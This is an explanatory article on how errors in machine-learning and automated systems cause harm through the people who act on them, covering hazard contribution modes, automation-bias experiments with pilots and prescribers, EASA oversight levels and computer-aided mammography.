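# Hazards that arise when people act on the outputs of machine-learning systems

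## How a model's error reaches harm through the person who acts on it

A machine-learning system is a program that has learned its task from example data, whereas conventional software follows rules that somebody wrote. Many of these systems only give information to a person, who then decides what to do. They mark a patch on a scan, estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate, suggest a name for a face in a camera image, or warn a driver to look up. A wrong output from such a system causes harm only if someone acts on it or fails to act because of it, so anyone assessing the system's safety has to study the clinician, pilot, analyst or driver as well as the software.

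One well-documented example comes from a military system that did not use machine learning. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the crew of an American Patriot air-defence battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar picked up a British Tornado jet. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading directly at them. The system requested the signal that identifies friendly aircraft and received no answer. The crew fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed the two airmen instantly. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) later told Parliament that the contributory factors included the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment and the wide criteria for "anti-radiation missile" in the Patriot's software. Engineers had programmed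 those criteria by hand, but a trained classifier that displayed the same symbol would have left the crew facing the same decision.

The missile symbol was an output error, meaning an output that differs from the correct value, whether or not it harms anyone. The crew were the operator, the term for whoever receives the output and decides or acts. A hazard is a state of the whole system, including its people, from which harm can follow. The textbook chapter *Safety*, written for engineers who build products with machine learning, adds that a hazard is necessary for an accident but does not guarantee one. Here the hazard was an armed crew who mistook a friendly aircraft for an incoming missile. It might have passed, since the board of inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held their fire. The symbol led to the two deaths through the decision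 to launch, a route called a human-mediated path.

A model's error can also cause harm by leading someone not to act. Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to score the danger facing a victim of domestic violence. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) recounts how an officer in Madrid clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions about Lobna Hemid, whose husband regularly punched and kicked her. The algorithm rated her risk as low. The police accepted the score, and Hemid went home with no further protection. Her husband spent that night in custody, got out the next day, and stabbed her to death seven weeks later.

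That score was not clearly an output error. The missile symbol was wrong because the object was an aircraft, but "low risk" does not mean that nothing will happen. Even with an excellent scoring system, there would be some killings among the people rated low risk. One can check such a score only over many cases, by comparing the stated risk with how often attacks followed. Statisticians call agreement between the two calibration. In a well-calibrated system, about 90% of the outputs given with 90% confidence should prove correct.

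The evidence can be even less clear when a system has learned components. In 2021 Acclarent announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi, a navigation system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Two patients who suffered strokes after injuries to a carotid artery have sued, and one of them alleges that the system "misled and misdirected" her surgeon. Reuters, which reported the cases in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, could not verify the allegations, and Acclarent denies them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury from the roughly three years before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. The agency does not intend such reports to establish causes, and they may be incomplete. An outsider cannot tell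 from the counts alone whether the display was wrong, the surgeon misread a correct display, or neither made a difference. Manufacturers' disclosures do not help much either. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices, of which 30 had disclosures that mentioned user error as a risk.

### Four hazard contribution modes

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies the ways a learned component's output can bring a larger system into a hazardous state, based on whether the output is expected and whether it is accurate. An output is expected if it is consistent with the component's performance during validation, and unexpected if the developers neither saw nor anticipated anything like it. It is accurate if it is close enough to a reference value, and "with error" otherwise.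 The reference value is the true answer where one exists, and otherwise the best value by the measure the component learned to optimise.

Combining the two distinctions gives four hazard contribution modes, which Smith and colleagues illustrate mostly with vehicles. In the *expected and accurate* mode, a lane-keeping function correctly locates lane markings that a road crew has removed but that are still visible. It also estimates the distance to them correctly, and the car drifts into the neighbouring lane. In the *expected with error* mode, the markings are normal, but sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem farther away than it is, so a correction meant to keep the car in its lane steers it out of the lane.

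In an example of the *unexpected and accurate* mode, a drone has learned by trial and error to avoid collisions by banking left, which often works. It then meets a piloted aircraft head-on at short range, where the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right. The drone banks left while the pilot banks right, which puts them back on a collision course. The drone's choice is dangerous here only because the pilot correctly banks right. For the *unexpected with error* mode, Smith and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector with good average test results that misses a person in dark clothing against a dark background, so the brakes never engage.

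This scheme separates accuracy from hazard by measuring an output against three standards: bounds on accuracy, a requirement, and a safety threshold. The requirement may be looser than the accuracy bounds, so an imprecise output can still be acceptable in operation, but an output that violates the requirement has failed. Engineers derive the safety threshold from the state of the whole system and then apportion it to the component. A failed output does not necessarily cross that threshold. For example, a distance estimate that is off by a metre poses no hazard on a wide road with no other car in sight. Smith and colleagues therefore distinguish their hazard contribution modes, which contribute to a hazard by definition, from the failure modes that engineers traditionally list, which may or may not do so.

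An accurate output can lead to harm if the reference value leaves out something that matters. The lane-keeping function measured its distance accurately, but from the wrong line. In medicine, the same problem can arise in ordinary circumstances from a decision rule that looks sensible. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients because the treatment has side effects. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. The hospital then treats only the patients with the better prognosis, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited from it.

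An invented example shows how the harm can go unnoticed. Suppose that under the old policy, with everyone treated, 70% of the slow-tumour patients and 40% of the fast-tumour patients were alive at six months, and the model learns these rates. Under the new policy, the slow group stays at 70% and the untreated fast group falls to 25%. The wider gap between the groups makes survivors easier to tell from non-survivors. If the groups are of equal size, the AUC, the usual measure of this ability (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), rises from about 0.65 to 0.73. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was doing well. Checking calibration would reveal the problem, because the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which 25% survived. But good calibration doesn't prove that a model is useful either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for their simple setting, that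 a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes, and so was useless for the decision.

### What changes when a person reads the output

The radiotherapy example fits the scheme poorly, since the harm comes from what clinicians do with a correct number. An operator is an unusual kind of component. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a component's contribution often depends on other components and their interactions, but leave that analysis out of scope.

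When a person acts on a model's output, errors past a certain size become less dangerous as they grow, because the person is more likely to notice them. Smith and colleagues draw the safety threshold as a line on a scale of growing error, while warning that the picture is simplified. That is a reasonable first approximation when the output directly controls a steering wheel. But a physician would reject a recommended dose a thousand times too high, and may well give a patient one that is double what it should be.

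The scheme defines "unexpected" relative to the developers' experience during validation, but the operator never saw the validation and may be surprised by different outputs. A warning that the developers saw every day in testing can astonish a pilot, who then checks the instruments. The operator has no reason to check an output that looks ordinary on the screen, even if no developer anticipated it.

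An operator can draw conclusions that the output does not contain. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes consumers whose home heart monitors displayed "normal sinus rhythm" while they were having a heart attack. The devices could not detect heart attacks, and their makers did not offer them for that purpose. Some users delayed seeking care. The readings may have been accurate about rhythm, but the users wrongly inferred "my heart is fine" from "my rhythm is normal", and a more accurate rhythm detector would not have prevented that mistake. Late warnings can do similar damage, because even a correct warning is of little use once the operator has committed to a course of action. Hazard analysts look for such deviations using prompts called guidewords, such as "no", "late" and "more".

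### Automation bias and its relatives

Psychologists were studying how people use imperfect automation well before current machine-learning systems, mainly in aviation and industrial process control. Their central term is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of an alert, over other available evidence. For example, a driver may follow a navigation system down a road signposted as closed. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

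Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistakes. A commission error is doing something wrong because the system advised it, as when a doctor withholds a safe drug after a false alert. An omission error is missing something because the system did not point it out, as when a doctor prescribes a dangerous drug because no alert appears. Complacency is related, and means monitoring a system too little when it usually works. For example, a nurse might stop checking a monitor that has been right for months. Under-reliance is the opposite problem of rejecting or ignoring a correct output, as when a doctor dismisses a genuine allergy warning because the last twenty were pointless.

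*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees each prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients. Every patient's list of drugs contained one that was clearly dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the software flagged the dangerous drug. In others it missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alert about a safe one, and in a control condition it did no checking. The students could consult a standard drug reference throughout, and were told that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check.

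| Share of scenarios in which students... | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| prescribed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| withheld a safe drug that the experimenters were tracking | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The false alerts led to commission errors in nearly two-thirds of the scenarios, even though the students had the means to refute them. Students prescribed the dangerous drug in 77.8% of the scenarios where the software failed to flag it, but they also did so in about half the scenarios with no software, so the missing alert accounts for 28.7 percentage points. When the alerts were correct, students still prescribed the dangerous drug in 8.3% of the scenarios. Lyell and colleagues score these cases as omission errors because the patient gets the dangerous drug either way, but they are cases of under-reliance, since the student overrode a correct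 alert.

The software can still be worth using. On these figures, it would have to overlook the dangerous drug in nearly six out of ten scenarios before its users missed as many as people working without it. This calculation excludes false alerts and assumes that users would keep trusting such a poor system, which is doubtful. The participants were also students in a simulation, most of whom rated their own knowledge of medicines as fair. Results may differ for experienced prescribers, who might catch more errors or check less.

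*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists the conditions under which people are least likely to catch an error: the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine's advice is that a case is normal. This is a particular problem for machine learning, because a model applied to a patient unlike those in its training data may give a confident but wrong "low risk" result to a clinician who has stopped checking after months of good performance.

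A high acceptance rate on its own is weak evidence of bias. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* cites a 2014 study in which officers accepted VioGén's rating 95% of the time. If about that share of the ratings deserved acceptance, careful officers would accept them just as often. Assessing bias requires knowing how often officers accepted ratings that were wrong.

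### How much harm a type of error does

That acceptance rate for wrong outputs is the middle term of a simple formula. For any one type of output error,

harm rate = frequency of the error × chance that the operator acts on it × chance that the action does harm before someone corrects it.

Acting on a model's output has to include doing nothing when the output is falsely reassuring. The result is a rate of harmful events per output. Ranking risks would also mean weighing the severity of the harm, as safety engineers ordinarily do.

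In an invented example, a model makes two types of error. The conspicuous type occurs in 1 of every 100 outputs, but it looks so odd that operators act on it only 2% of the time. The plausible type occurs in 1 of every 1,000 outputs, and operators act on it 60% of the time. For both types, half of the resulting actions do harm before anyone steps in.

| Invented example | Conspicuous error | Plausible error |
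|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100,000 outputs | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors that operators act on | 20 | 60 |
| Harmful events | 10 | 30 |

Plausible errors are a tenth as common as conspicuous ones but do three times as much harm in total. A developer who looks only at accuracy will work on the wrong kind. Halving the conspicuous errors cuts the number of errors by 45% but the harm by only an eighth. Eliminating the plausible errors cuts the number by only 9% but the harm by three-quarters.

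The formula holds only if every factor refers to the same type of error. Multiplying a system's overall error rate by its users' overall acceptance rate gives a meaningless number, because people accept outputs selectively, and their errors are statistically dependent on the system's when both tend to miss the same cases. The formula also does not separate the harm a system adds from harm that would have happened anyway. That requires subtracting a baseline, such as the half of the dangerous drugs that the students overlooked unaided.

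Whether someone can correct a mistaken decision before it causes harm depends mostly on the setting. A pharmacist may stop a bad prescription before the patient takes it. The Patriot crew could not reverse their decision once it was made. Seven weeks passed between Hemid's low score and her death, long enough for someone to review her case if they had had a reason to.

The middle factor is harder to predict, but three questions help in any setting. The first is whether the operator notices that the output is wrong, which depends on what other evidence is available. The students could check a drug reference, while the Patriot crew had only a symbol and an unanswered signal.

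A label such as "Low Risk" on the display does not show whether a case fell just inside the category or well inside it, so the operator cannot tell which cases deserve a second look.

Lyell and colleagues explicitly made students responsible for catching the software's errors, but the students still prescribed the dangerous drug in more than three-quarters of the scenarios where the software overlooked it.

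## Pilots and false engine-fire warnings in simulator experiments

Airline pilots practise cross-checking their instruments, and a cockpit has many to check, so they might catch more of a system's errors than Lyell's medical students did. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, the psychologist Linda Skitka and their colleagues, some of them at NASA, tested this in flight simulators. The term "automation bias" comes from these experiments. They used conventional software, not machine learning, to produce the warnings, and the experimenters decided in advance when the software would be wrong.

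### Shutting down a healthy engine

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports the best-known experiment, which recruited pilots who flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which screens have replaced most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes the set-up. The pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the system that collects engine warnings on one screen falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

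Almost all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Teaching them this rule again would probably not have helped, because they already knew it and didn't apply it.

The pilots' decision was partly defensible, because an airliner can keep flying after its crew shuts down one engine, while an engine fire that the crew ignores can destroy it. Pilots also rehearse emergencies in simulators, so a fire warning may be more believable there than on an ordinary flight. But neither reason explains the pilots' false memories. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recounts that pilots in this experiment and a later one justified the shutdown by "remembering" several indicators that had confirmed the fire,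 although those indicators had shown no sign of one.

Mosier attributes these phantom memories to experience, which leads pilots to see what they expect to see. The memories do not show how the error came about, because a pilot could form one after never looking at the other indicators, looking but giving them too little weight, or looking without taking them in. In each case, an operator's sincere account of the evidence behind a decision can be wrong, so accident investigators need a record of what the displays showed.

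Pilots who reported a stronger inner sense of accountability for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier takes this as a sign that accountability encourages careful analysis. Conscientious pilots may also be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, in which case making a careless pilot accountable would change little.

### The same task with and without an aid

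Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that compared people working with and without an automated aid. Eighty undergraduates did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. There were 100 such events over eight sessions of about eight minutes each.

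Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events, and six other times it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
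| Missed events, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it, and followed 65% of the wrong instructions. They still did better overall, because the aid produced about 11.2 extra correct responses when it was right and about 6.2 extra mistakes when it was wrong, for a net gain of about five.

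That total gives every mistake equal weight. If mistakes caused by the aid did 1.8 times as much harm as other mistakes, the gain would disappear. In a cockpit the ratio could easily be higher, since shutting down a working engine is worse than reporting a position late. The gain also depends on how often the aid is wrong, which was 12% of events in the experiment. If the students' behavior stayed the same, they would do better without the aid once it was wrong on more than about 20% of events.

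The students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they similarly underestimated the accuracy of its instructions. So a person can underrate a system's accuracy and still follow it too often. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors. Skitka compares this with social loafing, people's tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone.

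### A second crew member and a warning about bias

If people put in less effort because they share a task with a computer, adding a second person could help by catching what the first missed, or make things worse if each leaves the checking to the other. In Skitka's next experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, each with a pilot and a co-pilot. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, but only the pilot pressed the buttons.

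Adding a second person did not significantly change the rate of either kind of error. Crews of both sizes taken together missed an average of 1.85 events out of six, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment would probably have detected an improvement that large. The two students evidently did not work as independent checks, perhaps because the lack of an alert from the aid reassured them both.

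However, the co-pilots in the experiment had a poor chance to help. They were students with a few minutes' practice, and they had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. In a parallel study with professional pilots, NASA found that automation bias persisted in crews of two. But that study had no pilots flying alone, so it cannot show whether a single pilot would have done worse.

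Skitka also varied the training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the first group followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group's improvement was statistically significant. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect, and no form of training reduced omission errors.

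A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts and teams as well as novices. Skitka's result is compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". Her best-trained group made a third fewer commission errors than the first group, a worthwhile reduction, but still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The difference between the two kinds of error also makes sense, because a trained person can check a suspicious instruction but has to keep watching everything to catch a problem the system doesn't report.

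### When a more accurate system makes each error more dangerous

People find it hard to keep watching automation that rarely fails when they have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people detected failures of an automated monitoring system in a simulated cockpit. When people also had other flying tasks, they detected far fewer failures if the automation's reliability stayed constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the automation's reliability.

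The second result suggests that complacency has much to do with how people divide their attention. A pilot with three tasks will reasonably spend less time on the one that a machine seems to be handling well, and so will a driver supervising a car that steers itself. This frees time for tasks that need it, but becomes dangerous when someone checks the machine too seldom to notice a failure in time.

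In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) conclude from this research that higher accuracy, paradoxically, makes automation bias more likely. They cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more such errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids that alternated between high and low accuracy. The alternating aids were both less accurate on average and less steady. People may stay alert because the average accuracy is low, or because a recent run of failures has put them on guard. If the second explanation is right, a small improvement to an already steady system might hardly affect how closely people watch it.

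Even if the paradox holds, a more accurate system can still do less harm in total. Harm depends on both the frequency of errors, which accuracy lowers, and the chance that the operator acts on one, which complacency raises. In an invented example, an update reduces the number of wrong outputs from 200 to 100 in every 10,000, but pilots become less watchful and act on 90% of them instead of 30%. Wrong actions rise from 60 to 90. If the update had cut the wrong outputs to 50, wrong actions would have fallen to 45, despite the same loss of vigilance.

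So the number of wrong actions falls whenever errors shrink by a larger factor than acceptance grows. Acceptance cannot exceed 100%, which limits the damage. If operators already follow 65% of wrong instructions, as Skitka's students did, any update that removes more than 35% of the errors must reduce the number of wrong actions, however complacent the operators become. The paradox is most worrying where operators now catch nearly every error, because their acceptance can grow by the largest factor.

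This calculation could be wrong if pilots lose practice at flying without the aid and become less likely to correct a mistake in time, or if the errors that remain after an update are more serious than those it removed. A pilot using a very accurate system may go years without seeing it fail, so an airline's ordinary records will contain too few errors to show how pilots respond to them. The practical alternative is to insert false outputs in a simulator, as Mosier and Skitka did.

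### From scripted warnings to learned models

Much of this should apply to machine learning, because how engineers built the software should matter less than what the pilot sees, how often the system has been right and how much other work the pilot has. But the experiments made checking unusually easy. Skitka's students could check the aid against gauges that were on the same screen and never wrong.

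Real cockpits give pilots fewer ways to check a display than these experiments did. Mosier points out that the crew of a modern airliner often cannot compare a display with the outside world, and must instead judge whether the displays are consistent with one another. Even an accurate display can then mislead them. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into mountains near Strasbourg after its crew seem to have misread a display that correctly showed what the aircraft would do. The pilots had apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the flight control unit was in another mode, where the setting "−33" commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

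In another experiment, Mosier and her colleagues found that pilots normally took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more often when the information conflicted. When they had to diagnose a problem quickly, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and diagnosed it less accurately.

A learned model can make the problem harder when no simple gauge provides a separate check on its output. If a vision system misidentifies an object in a camera image, the operator may have only the same image to check it against. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested people in this position in medicine. In the study, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from an AI system.

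The pathologists did better overall with the AI, as Skitka's students had with their aid. Rosbach and colleagues also report a 7% rate of automation bias, meaning that a pathologist who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing inaccurate AI advice. This figure is not comparable to the students' 65%, because Skitka counted how often people followed a wrong instruction, while Rosbach and colleagues counted only reversals of correct answers. The pathologists had also already judged each image once without help.

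Because the experts answered in percentages, the experiment could detect subtler effects than a record of whether pilots shut down an engine. The experts moved part of the way towards the AI's figure, giving it nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. Under time pressure they gave it more weight. They did not reverse correct answers more often when hurried, but when they did, their final answers were further from the truth, which a count of accepted and rejected outputs would not have shown.

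Kahn and colleagues found some evidence that background affects automation bias. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify a military target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public who had done the same task. Military education may explain the difference, but so may the cadets' choice of a military career or the academy's selection process. The experiment was an online survey that took a median of 12 minutes, so it is weak evidence of how an officer would behave late in a long shift, after months with a system that had seldom failed.

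Greater suspicion is not always safer either. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The Patriot crew in 2003 made the opposite mistake by accepting a wrong symbol. Training crews simply to distrust their displays would have helped guard against the Patriot crew's mistake but made the *Vincennes* disaster more likely.

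### How the European regulator grades the pilot's role

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how they share work with people. Level 1 is assistance, in which a system adds to what the pilot perceives (1A) or helps the pilot choose what to do (1B). Level 2 is human-AI teaming. At Level 2A the system carries out tasks under the pilot's direction, and at Level 2B it can also make some decisions while the pilot supervises. The pilot keeps full authority up to Level 2A and partial authority at Level 2B. Level 3 is advanced automation, which leaves people a limited role or none.

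Under the concept paper, developers should support human oversight by giving users explanations at a suitable time and level of detail, and by alerting them when the system leaves its intended operating conditions. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for systems at Levels 1 and 2.

A learned system that warned of engine fires would belong at Level 1, where the pilot decides. The pilots in the 1998 experiment also had full authority to leave the engine running, but almost none did. An alert about unfamiliar conditions could help by giving the pilot a reason to check. An explanation is less certain to help, because it comes from the same system that made the error and may make a false warning more convincing. A developer could test the explanation's effect by giving pilots false warnings in a simulator, with and without the explanation, and counting how many engines they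 shut down.

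## Radiologists reading mammograms with software prompts

A radiologist looking for breast cancer often has only the mammogram, a set of X-ray images of the breasts, whereas the pilots who shut down a healthy engine had five other indicators to consult. Any software that advises the radiologist has analysed the same images. In a screening programme, specialists called readers examine each woman's mammogram and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Fewer than 1% of the women have cancer. A reader can err by recalling a healthy woman or by failing to recall one who has cancer.

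Computer-aided detection (CAD) software is meant to reduce missed cancers. It searches the digitised mammogram for patterns that may indicate cancer, such as masses and small calcium deposits, and marks them with symbols called prompts. The radiologist then judges whether a marked spot looks malignant. American regulators approved the first such product for mammography in 1998. The review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* reports that the use of CAD with digital screening mammograms in the United States grew from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012.

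### Why an unmarked image reassures

Under the usual procedure, the reader first interprets the mammogram without the prompts, then displays them and checks whether they point to anything overlooked. Used this way, the software could only add suspicious areas to the reader's own list, so if it failed to mark a cancer, the reader would be no worse off than without it. In the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues note that the label of one leading product, the R2 ImageChecker, warned users against dropping a finding because the device had failed to mark it.

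The absence of prompts on a mammogram is more informative than their presence, because developers set CAD software to mark nearly all cancers, which also produces many false prompts. Evaluations of ImageChecker found that it marked up to 90% of cancers and placed about two prompts on the average case. In a hypothetical example, 80 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the software leaves 8 of those 80 mammograms unmarked, along with a quarter of the healthy ones. A marked mammogram then has about a 1% chance of showing cancer, hardly more than the 0.8% for all the women, while an unmarked one has a 0.3% chance.

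So a reader who is reassured by an unmarked image is not simply being careless, and Alberdi and colleagues point out that ignoring missing prompts altogether would throw away useful evidence. The danger is giving them too much weight. The 0.3% is an average over all unmarked mammograms, most of which look normal to the reader too, so it does not apply to one on which the reader has already noticed something odd.

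A reader reassured by the software may miss a cancer by stopping the search too soon, or by dismissing an ambiguous spot because the software did not mark it. Alberdi and colleagues also suggest that readers may become more lenient in their first judgment because they know that prompts will follow. This could happen even if readers obey the prescribed procedure and never change a decision because of a missing prompt, so a stricter instruction would not help.

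### Cancers that the software missed

The chapter draws on a decade of work by Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and Peter Ayton at City University in London. They started from a British trial in which 50 readers each judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with the ImageChecker software and once without. The software had no significant effect on the readers' average sensitivity (the share of cancers they recalled) or specificity (the share of healthy women they did not recall). But it missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show how readers respond when it fails.

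For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers. The software had missed 20 of the cancers, marking only the wrong places on 11 and nothing on 9. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the cases with the prompts, without knowing that the software would do much worse than before. They recalled so few of the patients with cancer that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without prompts, to find out whether the images were simply very hard to read.

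| Share of cancers recalled | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Software marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Software marked only other places | 53% | 66% |
| Software marked nothing | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |

The images were hard to read. After showing six experienced readers where the cancers were and asking for their judgments, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six cancers, readers recalled 33% of the cancers the software had not marked when they used it, and 54% when they did not.

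The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, which weakens the comparison. The group without prompts also did nine points better on cancers that the software had marked correctly, and recalled slightly more healthy women. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both could mean that this group was more inclined to recall any woman. If that accounts for all nine points, it would also account for about nine of the 25 points on unmarked cancers, leaving 16 to be explained by the missing prompts.

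Some readers did not notice that the software had become much worse. Only ten returned the final questionnaire. Four of them thought the software had missed the usual proportion of cancers, and five found its prompts more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

### Weaker readers gained and stronger readers lost

The original trial found no average effect, which could mean that readers ignored the prompts or that gains and losses cancelled out. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed its data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013) to find out which. They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of the 50 readers who missed it without prompts. They scored each reader's ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which gives zero for a reader who recalls women at random and one for a perfect reader. They then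 used regression to estimate how the software's effect varied with difficulty and ability.

Prompts raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8) when the 44 less able readers examined the 45 easier cancers, but lowered it by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7) when the six most able readers examined the 15 harder ones. That is about 32 more correct recalls in the first group and 13 fewer in the second, out of 3,000 readings of cancers, so these changes would barely affect an overall average.

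Strong readers find more hard cancers on their own, so they have more correct recalls to lose when the software fails to mark one. Without prompts, the six best readers recalled 40% of the hard cancers and the others 29%. The software had correctly marked only 4 of these 15 cancers, so its output was falsely reassuring for most of them, but a weaker reader would probably have missed those cases anyway.

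The finding about strong readers is less secure than the confidence interval suggests. Povyakalo and colleagues set the boundaries between groups after seeing the effects, and the group that did worse with prompts contained only six people. They also selected those six by their results without prompts, which then served as the baseline. Some of the six had probably been lucky, and would have done worse the next time with or without software. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this affected the result much, because a reader's ability score was only weakly related to sensitivity.

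In a further analysis of the trial, the researchers checked 5,839 reports to see which spots readers had marked as suspicious. With the software on, readers were more likely to judge a prompted spot malignant, even if they had also noticed it without the prompt. They were less likely to notice an unprompted cancer or to judge it malignant. So the prompts changed how readers interpreted what they saw, although the designers had meant them only to direct attention. With or without the software, about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer were for a harmless spot elsewhere on the mammogram. Researchers who count only recalls would score these as successes, even though the follow-up tests might examine the wrong place.

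### When the reader and the software miss the same cancers

A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, put this into a formula borrowed from the study of backup systems in engineering. Suppose that the software misses a particular cancer with probability m and a reader without prompts misses it with probability h. If neither influences the other, both miss that cancer with probability m × h. For a randomly chosen cancer, the probability is the average of m × h over all cancers. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

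chance that both miss = average m × average h + covariance of m and h.

The covariance is positive if the cancers that are hard for readers also tend to be hard for the software, and negative if the software does best where readers do worst. The British trial provides figures for calculating the covariance, with the 44 less able readers representing a typical reader.

| | Easy cancers (75%) | Hard cancers (25%) | All cancers |
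|---|---|---|---|
| Reader misses | 10% | 71% | 25% |
| Software misses | 18% | 73% | 32% |
| Both miss, with no influence | 2% | 52% | 14% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 25% × 32% = 8%, but readers and software both missed 14% of the cancers. The covariance accounts for the six-point difference. Even if readers recalled every cancer that the software marked, their misses would fall only from 25 in 100 to 14, not to 8. These figures are approximate, partly because Povyakalo and colleagues give slightly different totals for the cancers marked in two of their tables. Readers necessarily do worse on the "hard" cancers, because their own misses define the term, but the sorting did not guarantee that the software would also do worse on them.

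The calculations so far assume that the prompts do not influence the reader. Suppose a missing prompt raises the reader's miss rate from 10% to 15% on easy cancers and from 71% to 85% on hard ones. These increases are invented, but the second is close to the loss among the six most able readers. The reader and the software together would then miss 17.5% of cancers. The software would prevent fewer than 8 misses per 100 cancers, compared with the 17 we get by multiplying the averages.

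Real readers also dismiss some cancers that the software has marked. Strigini and colleagues therefore use two miss rates for the reader, one for when the software marks the cancer and one for when it does not. For each class of cancers,

reader's miss rate = software's miss rate × reader's miss rate without a correct prompt + software's success rate × reader's miss rate with one.

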